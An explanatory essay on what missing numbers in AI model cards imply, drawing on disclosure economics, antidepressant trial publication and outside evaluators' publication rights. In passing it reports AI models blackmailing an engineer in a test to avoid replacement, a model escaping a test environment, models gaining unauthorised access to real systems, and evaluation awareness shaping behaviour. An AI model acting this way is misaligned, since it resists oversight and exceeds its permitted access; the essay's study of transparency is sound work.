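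Developers can publish a doubtful result with a warning. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic wrote that one test of that model's ability to plan sabotage was "under-elicited", and that this reduced its confidence in the result. A warning is most useful when it includes the size and direction of the likely error. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that awareness of being tested appeared to shape Claude Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts. Anthropic gave little idea of whether this made the model behave better or worse, so readers don't know whether to be more or less worried.

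### Time and money

In a 2024 discussion of *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter suggested that a company would keep a policy secret only if the policy was weak. Another, who appeared to work at Anthropic, replied that reviewing internal documents for release "eats a bunch of time" and that someone might seize on a misinterpretation. The first commenter mostly withdrew the suggestion and agreed that companies get too little credit for sharing good policies.

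The exchange was about internal policies, which can be long and full of sensitive details. A test score needs much less review, so once a company has run a test and relied on the score in a decision, adding the score to the card takes very little work.

Lack of time is a better excuse for publishing a result late than for never publishing it. Anthropic and OpenAI both revise their cards after release, so either can add a figure that wasn't ready at launch. Lack of money is a good reason not to run an expensive trial with human participants, but then there is no result to withhold.

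### Legal and reputational risk

Companies have less reason to admit that they fear lawsuits or embarrassment, so most of what is known about these motives comes from outsiders. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that developers may keep training data secret partly to protect themselves from copyright claims. They also think that companies worried about their reputation may be reluctant to give outsiders access to models without safeguards.

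Copyright concerns have little to do with test scores. But a victim's lawyer might use a score on a dangerous-capability evaluation to show that the company knew about a danger. That risk could make a company reluctant to publish the score, the conclusion drawn from it, or anything in between, even though the public would have a strong interest in that information.

Fear for a company's reputation could explain almost any gap in a model card, so this motive is easy to allege but hard to prove. It is most plausible when the stated reasons don't explain the omission, as with the missing cyber figures for Claude Opus 4, but even then the evidence of motive is weak.

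### Do developers get punished for honesty?

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is the standard example of a company getting bad press for publishing an alarming result. The model's card was Anthropic's first to include a detailed alignment assessment. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails showing that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In one version of the test, it threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs.

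Anthropic had designed the test to leave the model almost no way of avoiding replacement other than blackmail, and explained this in the card. News outlets including the BBC and TechCrunch still put the blackmail in their headlines.

Anthropic later tested models from several companies and found that they too took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail and corporate espionage. A company that had never run such a test, or hadn't published the result, would have avoided the headlines even if its model behaved just as badly. Companies therefore have an incentive to say nothing, though that doesn't show how often they act on it.

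Anthropic, at least, kept publishing such results. Three months after the card came out, Anthropic and OpenAI published results from their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic has also published further research on blackmail and similar behaviour, and has reported in later cards that its models improved. OpenAI put the bad news about monitoring near the top of its Astra card.

Disclosure by one company can also prompt disclosure by another. Anthropic says it carried out an investigation in July 2026 because OpenAI had disclosed that a model escaped from a test environment. Anthropic then reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

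These examples are biased because they come from companies that chose to publish. A company that saw the headlines about Claude Opus 4 and quietly dropped a similar test from its next card would leave no evidence. Bad press may also have more effect on where companies put a result than on whether they publish it. Simula's complaint that Anthropic placed Mythos 5's setbacks beneath a reassuring headline is consistent with this, but also with ordinary marketing.

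There is little sign that users reward or punish openness. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found practically no relationship between downloads and the number of safety-related terms in a model's documentation among the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face (R² below 0.01, meaning that one explains less than 1% of the variation in the other). But counting terms is a crude measure, because it includes standard warnings that a model "may generate harmful content" and doesn't distinguish alarming findings from reassuring ones.

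Investors might react differently, but the evidence is weak. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* says that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial public offering price on the day Axios reported staff warnings about dangerous unreleased models, but it doesn't show that the warnings caused the fall. Axios got the story from people inside the companies, not from a model card, so leaving a result out of a card doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid bad coverage.

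### The charge of safetywashing

Some critics suspect model cards are a form of public relations. They call this "safetywashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how much it does for the environment. A company can safetywash by publishing a long list of tests that doesn't support its claim to be safe.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the company's "extensive reports and cards" when he defended its record in October 2026. He pointed out that people could suggest an ulterior motive for every decision he listed. No card could satisfy critics who treat a short one as concealment and a long one as advertising, so this is a fair answer to them.

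The charge is more useful when it leaves motives aside and compares the claims with the evidence. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why their models' results, which often look strong, are a sign of safety.

*New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* applies the argument to OpenAI's o3. OpenAI concluded that o3 could not yet meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. But it reported four biology tests, and o3 matched or beat human experts on three and scored near the top of the scale on the fourth. OpenAI didn't explain how it got from those results to its conclusion.

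The criticism is strong, and the usual reasons for secrecy don't apply, since OpenAI could have explained its reasoning without revealing a dangerous question or a trade secret. But the critic could make it only because OpenAI had published the scores and the human baselines. If OpenAI had written only that o3 was below its threshold, it would have given readers less evidence and been harder to criticize.

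## What should a reader infer from a missing number?

Economists have studied a version of this question since the early 1980s: what should buyers infer when a seller knows and could prove a product's quality but doesn't disclose it? The best-known answer is that buyers should assume the worst, but this depends on conditions that AI developers and their readers only partly meet.

### How silence comes to mean the worst

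Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both published the argument in 1981, and economists now call it unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who can report or conceal each fact about his product but can't lie. The argument assumes that buyers can verify what the salesman reports, that reporting is free, and that buyers know when he is concealing something.

Suppose many developers run the same safety test, on which a higher score means a safer model, and their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer wants its model to look as safe as possible. If nobody published, readers would estimate every score at 50, the average. Developers that scored above 50 would then gain by publishing, and readers would infer that the rest scored 50 or less.

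| Round | Readers' estimate for a silent developer | Developers that now gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Those above 50 |
| 2 | 25 | Those from 25 to 50 |
| 3 | 12.5 | Those from 12.5 to 25 |
| 4 | 6.25 | Those from 6.25 to 12.5 |

By the seventh round the estimate is below 1. The rounds are steps in an argument and take no time, so a developer that can follow the argument publishes at once. Only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. On a dangerous-capability evaluation, where a high score is alarming, the same reasoning leads readers to infer that a withheld score is near 100.

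Milgrom proves the result without any rounds. A seller can always publish everything, so no seller has to accept a lower estimate than its evidence deserves. But buyers who understand how sellers behave are right on average, so if one seller got a better estimate than it deserved, another would have to get a worse one. That seller would publish instead. Every seller therefore ends up with the estimate it deserves, and concealment gains nothing. (There is another possible outcome, in which buyers ignore all reports and sellers don't bother to make useful ones. Milgrom sets it aside because a buyer wouldn't really ignore precise evidence about the product.)

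Companies obviously do withhold things, so at least one of the assumptions must often be false.

### If publishing has a cost

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. Suppose that publishing a score hurts a developer as much as losing 10 points of perceived safety. A developer that publishes a score of 20 is left with the equivalent of 10. If everyone below 20 stays silent, readers estimate silent developers at 10, so this developer does equally well either way. Only developers that score above 20 therefore have a reason to publish.

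In this example the cut-off is always twice the cost. At a cost of 50 points, even a perfect score isn't worth publishing, so readers can't infer anything about the score from its absence.

The penalty for publishing may depend on the score, however. Information hazards, for instance, arise mostly from alarming results. Suppose that publishing a score below 40 carries a penalty of 30 points and publishing a higher one carries none. Developers with scores above 40 still publish, those with lower scores don't, and readers estimate the withheld scores at 20. A developer may be sincere about withholding its score because of the hazard, but readers can still conclude that the score was below 40, because a higher one would have posed no hazard.

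### If readers don't know whether a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information, such as an earnings forecast, that would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. He answered that investors may not know whether a manager has any information, so a manager who withholds bad news can look the same to them as one who has no news.

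The same reasoning applies to a safety test that a developer may or may not have run. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with higher scores again meaning a safer model. Let *q* be the probability that a developer has a result, and let *t* be the score below which the developer withholds it.

Two groups are silent. Developers with no result make up 1 − *q* of the total, and readers expect their models to average 1/2. Developers with a result below *t* make up *qt* of the total and average *t*/2. Readers can't tell the groups apart, so their estimate for any silent developer is

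[(1 − *q*)/2 + *qt*²/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *qt*].

A developer that scores exactly *t* must do equally well by publishing and by staying silent, so this estimate has to equal *t*. Rearranging gives

*qt*² + 2(1 − *q*)*t* − (1 − *q*) = 0,

and the positive solution is

*t* = [√(1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)]/*q*.

If *q* is 3/4, the square root of 1 − *q* is 1/2, and *t* is (1/2 − 1/4)/(3/4), or 1/3. We can check this with 12 developers. Three have no result and would average 1/2. Nine have a result, and three of those withhold it because they score below 1/3, with an average of 1/6. The six developers that publish no number therefore average (3 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/6)/6, or 1/3, which equals *t*.

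Half of the silent developers in this example have nothing to hide. The proportion depends on how likely readers think it is that a result exists:

| Chance that a developer holds a result | Scores that stay hidden | Developers that are silent | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | Below 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | Below 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
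| 99% | Below 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

A little doubt protects a lot of bad results. Even when 99% of developers hold a result, the worst 9% of scores stay hidden.

A developer loses this protection when its card lists a test without the result, because readers then know that the result exists. Google did this in its April 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If readers judge developers harshly for such gaps but overlook tests that a card never mentions, developers have a reason to stop naming their tests.

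The argument also assumes that a developer with no result can't prove that it has none. It can at least say so, as Anthropic did when it said it hadn't tested Claude Sonnet 4 on its large simulated networks. If such a statement were a lie, any employee could expose it. If most developers that skip a test say so, readers should be more suspicious of a developer that publishes neither a result nor a statement that it skipped the test.

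The basic pattern also holds when investors have information of their own. In the model in *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023), the manager still publishes only sufficiently good news, whether disclosure is costly or investors doubt that the manager has information to disclose. More public information can also lead to more voluntary disclosure. This result is about share prices, so it is only a hint that outside test results could prompt AI developers to publish more of their own.

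### What "below the threshold" means

A qualitative summary such as "below the threshold" gives a range of possible scores. Milgrom's argument covers this case because his salesman can be as vague as he likes, as long as what he says is true. If the salesman says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much.

Unravelling can happen inside a range too. Suppose a dangerous-capability evaluation has a threshold of 50, and lower scores are more reassuring. A developer whose model scores below 50 can print the score or write "below the threshold". If readers took the phrase to mean 25, the middle of the range, every developer with a score under 25 would print it. The phrase would then cover only scores from 25 to 50, so readers would raise their estimate to 37.5, and developers with scores under 37.5 would print theirs. As this continued,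 readers would come to take "below the threshold" to mean a score just under 50.

A reader who always assumes the worst value would usually be too pessimistic, though. If printing the number is as bad for the company as losing 5 points, the process stops when the phrase covers scores from 40 to 50, and the best estimate is 45. If a company describes all its results in words, good or bad, readers have no reason to move their estimate from the middle of the phrase's full range. Habit is a better explanation for a missing number at a company that rarely prints numbers than in a case like Claude Opus 4's, where only some of the cyber figures were missing.

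The right assumption also depends on what the reader has to decide. A regulator may reasonably act as though the score were 49 if an unnecessary safeguard would do much less harm than a missed danger. But a researcher who entered 49 in a table for every vaguely described model would be treating the company's writing style as a measurement.

When a model card gives a qualitative summary, a missing number is harder to excuse on the grounds that no result exists than when the card says nothing, because a claim that a model scored below a threshold implies that someone has a score. But many summaries draw on several tests and some expert judgement, so there may be no single number to report.

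A reader cannot always infer the worst possible value from a phrase that replaces a number. "Below the threshold" gives a limit for SecureBio's virology test, because Anthropic and OpenAI publish their thresholds for it. The same phrase would not have given a usable limit for Google's cyber tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and neither does Meta's description of Muse Spark's remaining risk as "acceptable".

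### A summary with room for only the best results

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the evidence. The salesman reports his best results, and the buyer assumes that the unreported ones are no better than the weakest one reported. If a developer runs ten safety tests and puts scores of 90, 85 and 80 in its summary, readers should assume that the other seven scores are at most 80. Many of those scores could still be good, so leaving a result out of a one-page summary is much weaker evidence of a problem than leaving it out of a 200-page card.

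Readers need to know how many tests there were, though. Suppose developers with equally good models each publish their best three scores, and each test gives an independent score spread evenly from 0 to 100. A developer that ran ten tests can expect its published scores to average about 82, compared with about 94 for one that ran thirty and 50 for one that ran only three. Milgrom suggests treating the number of results as something the buyer can't verify, as is usually the case with AI model cards, but he leaves that case to others.

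### Are readers sceptical enough?

All of this assumes that readers work out what a missing number implies. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested that assumption in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a laboratory game in which a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. They also asked the players about their beliefs, to see whether their choices followed from them.

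Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were right. Many receivers were "insufficiently skeptical" about what senders had withheld, unless they got repeated feedback.

Suppose the sender has a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and wants the receiver to guess high. A trusting receiver who sees no number guesses 3, the average. A sender with a 1 or a 2 then does better by staying silent, so the withheld numbers average 1.5 and the receiver's guess is twice as high as it should be. If the receiver finds out the real number after each round, he can learn to guess lower, and a sender with a 2 will start to disclose it.

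Developers with low scores can also benefit from silence when only some readers are trusting. In the earlier example, safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and every developer is known to have a score and can publish it for free. If half the readers assume a silent developer scored 50 and the other half work out the true average for silent developers, those scoring below 33 stay silent. The sceptical readers correctly estimate that silent developers average about 17, but the average estimate across all readers is 33, which is higher than any of these developers would get by publishing. If only a fifth of readers are trusting, only developers scoring below about 17 stay silent.

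People who read model cards seldom get the feedback that helped receivers in the experiment, because withheld results usually stay withheld. One exception came in May 2025, when Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing results. A biosecurity researcher is probably more sceptical than most people in a laboratory game, but a customer who skims the summary may well be less sceptical.

### The missing antidepressant trials

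Medicine offers a rare chance to examine results that were left unpublished. Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to support an application to sell a drug. They must state their methods in advance and later report the results those methods produced. The FDA therefore has the results of trials that never appeared in a journal.

For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. They searched databases and review articles for a journal article matching each trial, then asked the manufacturers.

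| FDA's verdict on the trial | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive, against the FDA's verdict | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable (12) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative (24) | 3 | 5 | 16 |

In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared positive, but the FDA's figure was 51%. The drugs also looked more effective than they were, with an average effect of 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data (on this scale 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium). The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, so they don't seem to have gone unpublished because they were small.

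In this case a sceptical reader would have been right to treat an unpublished trial as bad news, since 22 of the 23 were not positive, but wrong to assume that the drugs did not work. According to the FDA's data, the average effect size in the unpublished trials was 0.15, which is small but above zero, and each of the 12 drugs beat a placebo when Turner and colleagues combined its trials.

The 11 trials in the middle column show why looking only for gaps is not enough. In each, the result that the company had named in advance as the main one was not statistically significant. The article emphasized a different, positive result, and in nine cases left out the original one. A reader of the article would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

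Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the trials or journals had rejected them. They accepted that some trials may have had flaws, but thought companies owed the patients a "cogent public reason" for not publishing. AI developers decide what goes in their own model cards, so rejection by a journal can't explain a missing number.

Publication later improved. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found articles that agreed with the FDA for all 15 positive trials of newer antidepressants and 7 of the 15 negative ones. In the earlier study, only 3 of the 36 trials that weren't positive had such an article.

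### Which assumptions fit AI cards?

Readers of AI model cards can seldom check the facts they are given and can almost never check whether the developer has reported everything it knows, whereas the buyer in Milgrom's model can check both. Wan and colleagues found that IBM was the only one of 13 companies to have published a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. Outside reviewers could check more, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that if their findings stay private, the public can't judge the scope or quality of the review.

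Weak verification makes both published and missing numbers less informative. A developer with an alarming score could test the model again with weaker elicitation and truthfully publish a lower score. Developers that publish may therefore differ less from those that don't than the theory suggests.

Readers of AI model cards have good reason to be unsure whether a missing result exists. Wan and colleagues found that four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) both evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. For the other nine, a missing score could easily mean that nobody had run the test in time.

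A company's promises can reduce this doubt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated how firmly 12 companies had committed to sharing evaluation results, and gave Anthropic 77%, OpenAI 64% and Google DeepMind 43%. Google DeepMind had made no commitment to publish its results. The same missing number is therefore more suspicious in a card from Anthropic than in one from Google DeepMind, which perversely benefits from having promised less.

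Dye's argument also fits model cards less well because it treats having no result as bad luck, whereas a developer decides whether to run a test. A developer that expects a bad score and knows readers will notice if it is missing may prefer not to run the test. Readers who judge developers harshly for withholding results therefore also need to judge them harshly for not running tests they should have run.

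Real hazards justify withholding some information, but seldom a score. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which sets out a test of how well models resist jailbreaks, recommends publishing aggregate results and giving authorised reviewers controlled access to the detailed evidence. Publishing a prompt may do a lot of harm, while publishing the average score does almost none, so by Verrecchia's reasoning there are few innocent reasons to withhold the score.

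The assumption that fits worst is that everyone agrees which results are good. Wan and colleagues note that high capability scores help companies sell their products, whereas reporting a model's risks could expose them to lawsuits. The same score can do both, as when a model that solves every hacking exercise attracts security firms and worries regulators.

Suppose half of all developers want to look as capable as possible and the other half as harmless as possible, and readers don't know which is which. Every developer has a score, the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishing is free. Developers who want to look capable hide scores below 50, and the rest hide scores above 50. Silent developers then average 50, which is what readers would have guessed anyway, so no silent developer gains by publishing.

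A missing number is easier to interpret in some fields than in others. Few customers want help with a dangerous virus, so almost every developer would like a low score on a bioweapons test, and a missing score is some evidence that the result was high. A missing cyber score is more ambiguous, because the developer might be hiding either that the model is dangerous or that it is mediocre.

Verbal comparisons have the same problem. Anthropic used the phrase "meet or exceed" to describe the cyber abilities of its Mythos 5.1 models. A sceptical customer would take this to mean that the models are barely better than their predecessor, while a sceptical regulator would take it to mean that they could be far more dangerous.

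## What happens to results produced by outside evaluators?

Outside evaluators are organisations other than the developer that test the model or review the developer's evidence. The public may see their findings in a full report, in a paragraph of the developer's model card, or not at all. The developer decides what goes into its card, but much also depends on publication rights, the terms that set who may publish, edit or block the findings.

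### What an evaluator gets to see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluator's access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. With "black-box" access, evaluators can only send the model questions and read its output. "Grey-box" access also lets them see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. "White-box" access lets them see everything and fine-tune the model.

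Outside evaluators often have little time. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the longest period on Charnock and colleagues' scale is more than 20 working days. Evaluators with only a few days mostly have to use tests they already have, with little chance to fix one that goes wrong. They may miss a dangerous ability, or report one that more careful testing would have ruled out.

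For METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without some of its safeguards) and the model's raw chain of thought, and also answered a questionnaire. On Charnock and colleagues' scale, this is still black-box access, though with useful information added.

An evaluator can also work without the developer's help. METR lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models since March 2023, and marks 12 as partnerships with the developer. The other three had no company involvement and covered Chinese models from DeepSeek or the Qwen family. An evaluator that tests a public model on its own doesn't need permission to publish, but it usually has to wait for the release and can't ask what happened inside the company. A partner learns more, but much of it is confidential, so better access can give the developer more control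 over the evaluator's report.

### Why developers want limits

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gave the developers' view in a 2025 report on third-party assessments. It lists three reasons to hire or invite outside evaluators. They can check the developer's own work, for example by repeating a test on which a model fell just below a threshold. They can test the model with their own methods. They can also design tests for the developer's staff to use, supplying expertise the developer lacks.

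Findings from the last kind of work may never be published, and this needn't be suspicious. A virologist who helps a company write test questions is more like a consultant than an auditor, and few readers would expect a separate report from each consultant. But if the company mentions "outside experts" in a card without explaining what they did, readers may mistakenly think that someone independent checked the results.

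The Forum wants evaluators to receive only the information they need, and only after they show that they can protect it. Charnock and colleagues favour wider access but agree that it carries risks. Evaluators can use a model's word probabilities to work out details of its design, and people who evaluate models for several companies may carry know-how from one to another.

Hackers also target evaluators. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of its API keys (a code that lets software use a model) in 2026. The key only worked for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Still, a company could reasonably ask what would have happened if the key had given access to an unreleased model.

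METR thinks it is "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental leaks of intellectual property. The disagreement is mainly about what else a developer may remove. The Forum's report doesn't settle this, and it includes protocols for sharing findings in its list of remaining work.

### METR's terms for single models

METR grew out of ARC Evals, the team at the Alignment Research Center that tested GPT-4 in 2023. Most people who read about that work probably read OpenAI's description in the GPT-4 system card. METR now also publishes its own reports, often on the day a model comes out.

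METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI had let METR read the model's reasoning and had answered an "assurance checklist" of questions. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed the redactions in a comment on the forum LessWrong. METR had removed details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

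A list of withheld material like this one tells readers a lot without revealing secrets. No test scores are listed as withheld, so readers have no reason to suspect that a bad one is missing. The missing checklist is more serious, because METR relied partly on OpenAI's answers and readers can't fully judge how demanding the questions were. Printing the list in the report would also have been better, because more people would have seen it.

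In its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR explained its terms with OpenAI at the top and in a footnote. It had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR could freely publish anything based only on information that had since become public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

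METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI's review was only for confidentiality, and that METR changed no conclusions as a result of the review. There is no sign that OpenAI abused its position. But an informal understanding protects an evaluator only while both sides want to keep it, and it is most likely to fail when a finding is very bad for the company. If OpenAI had blocked a conclusion, readers might never have found out. METR therefore warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

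A company's veto can also affect a report without being used, because an evaluator that expects the company to object to a sentence may leave that sentence out of the draft. There is then no redaction to record, and the evaluator can truthfully say that the company's review changed nothing. METR gives no indication that this happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, but its statement about changes made during the review couldn't rule it out.

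### Leaving without a trace

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used them. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which of its non-public information could be published, and METR then wrote the public report.

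The companies had no right to approve the public text. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. It called this arrangement a "meaningful improvement" on earlier agreements, and it was, because a company that disliked a conclusion couldn't block publication.

The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without notice.

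Companies could also leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their information. Suppose six companies join such an exercise. Four monitor 90% of their AI agents' work, and two monitor 40%. If those two drop out after seeing their private reports, the public report will be correct about the remaining four but will give an average of 90%, when the average for all six was 73%.

The four companies that METR names stayed in the pilot, but readers can't tell whether a fifth left. Even if none did, companies could easily withdraw over a draft they disliked, which gave METR a reason to avoid unnecessary quarrels. METR could let readers see whether any company left by announcing the participants at the start, but some companies might then refuse to take part.

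### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next exercise, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examined a single company in much more depth. Four METR researchers studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw test scores for unreleased models, staff surveys and figures on computing power, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic still withheld relevant information from METR in a few cases.

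METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, along with the detailed description of the data METR had seen.

*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's summary, says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These terms seem to have been narrower than those described by the blogger thezvi, who writes that Anthropic could redact anything in the report.

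| Work | What the company could do | What METR told readers about the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Review the report before publication | A list of redactions, in a forum comment |
| Frontier Risk Report, begun in February 2026 | Redact its own non-public information, or leave silently | Only the redactions METR considered highly relevant |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approve the post, and block conclusions that rested on non-public information | The terms, and that no conclusion had changed |
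| Anthropic's research, August to October 2026 | Redact any non-public information, but not the overall conclusions | A table of the evidence affected |

METR's freedom to publish hasn't grown steadily. OpenAI had the right to approve the post on GPT-5.6 Sol, although no company could approve the text in the earlier pilot. At Anthropic, METR was freer to state its conclusions than it was with GPT-5.6 Sol, but it lost most of its best evidence for them.

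Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

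His argument is strongest for evidence about what causes the speed-up, such as a new training method. It is weaker for the size of the speed-up, since a competitor can't do much just by knowing that Anthropic is moving twice as fast. But the two aren't always easy to separate, because a table of gains in each area of research would show competitors where to look. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates.

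### Arguing about evidence that nobody can see

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI. Most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure is redacted.

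The philosopher Toby Ord objected that the published test scores could support a figure of about 1.4. One of Anthropic's models came from a much larger training run, and larger runs tend to bring a one-time jump in ability, which could make the whole trend look steeper. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were just the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic hadn't redacted, not the main reason for its conclusion.

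Ord may have found a real weakness in the public evidence, and the redacted evidence may still be strong enough to make up for it. Outsiders can't check, because they can't see what was redacted. METR admits that they have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem, because a second opinion helps most when evidence is ambiguous.

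Outsiders could still check a little. Rodriguez reports that an economist, Karthik Tadepalli, tested part of the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. METR had also published some remarks from its interviews. But a sceptic quoted in the Mother Jones article *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) thought the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence.

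OpenAI published its own study of the same subject soon afterwards, and Mother Jones found its data richer than those in METR's public report. On a similar measure, OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress. When a developer publishes its data and an outside evaluator is not allowed to, the developer's account can therefore be easier to check, although the developer still chose which data to include.

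### Who decides what is confidential?

SecureBio, which made the virology test that OpenAI and Anthropic use, has a stricter rule than any of METR's agreements. Under it, developers "have no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". They can read a draft and point out confidential business information. SecureBio also withholds dangerous biological details and tells readers whether a redaction materially affects its conclusions.

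SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that it helped to write. Charnock and colleagues describe AEF-1 as a set of "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, including enough access to carry out the intended assessment. SecureBio says it applies the standard by asking for versions of a model without safety training or filters, controlling the analysis and the wording of its public reports, and accepting no funding that depends on the results. It also says it discloses in the report if its access was too limited.

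SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 by publishing its own report or statement alongside the company's, to keep its findings from "being taken out of context". It did this for GPT-5.5. However, it promises separate reports only for results it considers appropriate to disclose publicly, so it could decide to keep a result private without breaking the rules.

SecureBio also withholds information from developers. It gives them overall statistics but not the solutions to its private tests, so that they can't train a model to pass particular questions. It keeps a separate set of tasks hidden from everyone and compares a model's performance on those with its performance on the rest. A large gap could mean that some of the other questions have leaked.

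The rule against hiding bad results would have been harder to apply to METR's work at Anthropic. SecureBio can refuse to let a company hide an embarrassing virology score, because SecureBio owns the test and the score reveals nothing about how the company built the model. METR was working with Anthropic's internal records, where a figure can be both embarrassing and a trade secret, and someone then has to decide whether it can be withheld. Much of the difference between SecureBio's terms and METR's may come from this rather than from SecureBio negotiating harder.

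ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, recommends "selective disclosure", which means being as open as possible while withholding details that could enable misuse or spoil a test. Its main examples of what to withhold do not include commercial secrets. The guidance advises evaluators to share more with trusted bodies than with the public, an approach similar to the Frontier Model Forum's tiers for biological tests. It also advises them to disclose their relationship with the developer.

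### When a government does the testing

A government institute can publish its own results too. In November 2024 the US and UK AI safety institutes released their first joint evaluation, which tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model solved 90% of the cyber tasks below expert level and 36% of the harder "apprentice" ones. In the jailbreak tests it gave "answers that should have been prevented".

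That last finding was unflattering, but Anthropic publicly welcomed the work. The finding was also only fairly mildly embarrassing, because the institutes noted that other research had found similar weaknesses in AI systems. The episode shows that a developer can tolerate some bad news from a government tester, but it doesn't show how the developer would react to a finding that threatened a release.

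The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, also publishes results in a form less tied to any one launch. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* charts success on cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, and on tasks such as simplified self-replication, against models' release dates. These charts show how quickly models are improving, but they are less useful for checking whether the institute agreed with the developer's findings in a particular model card.

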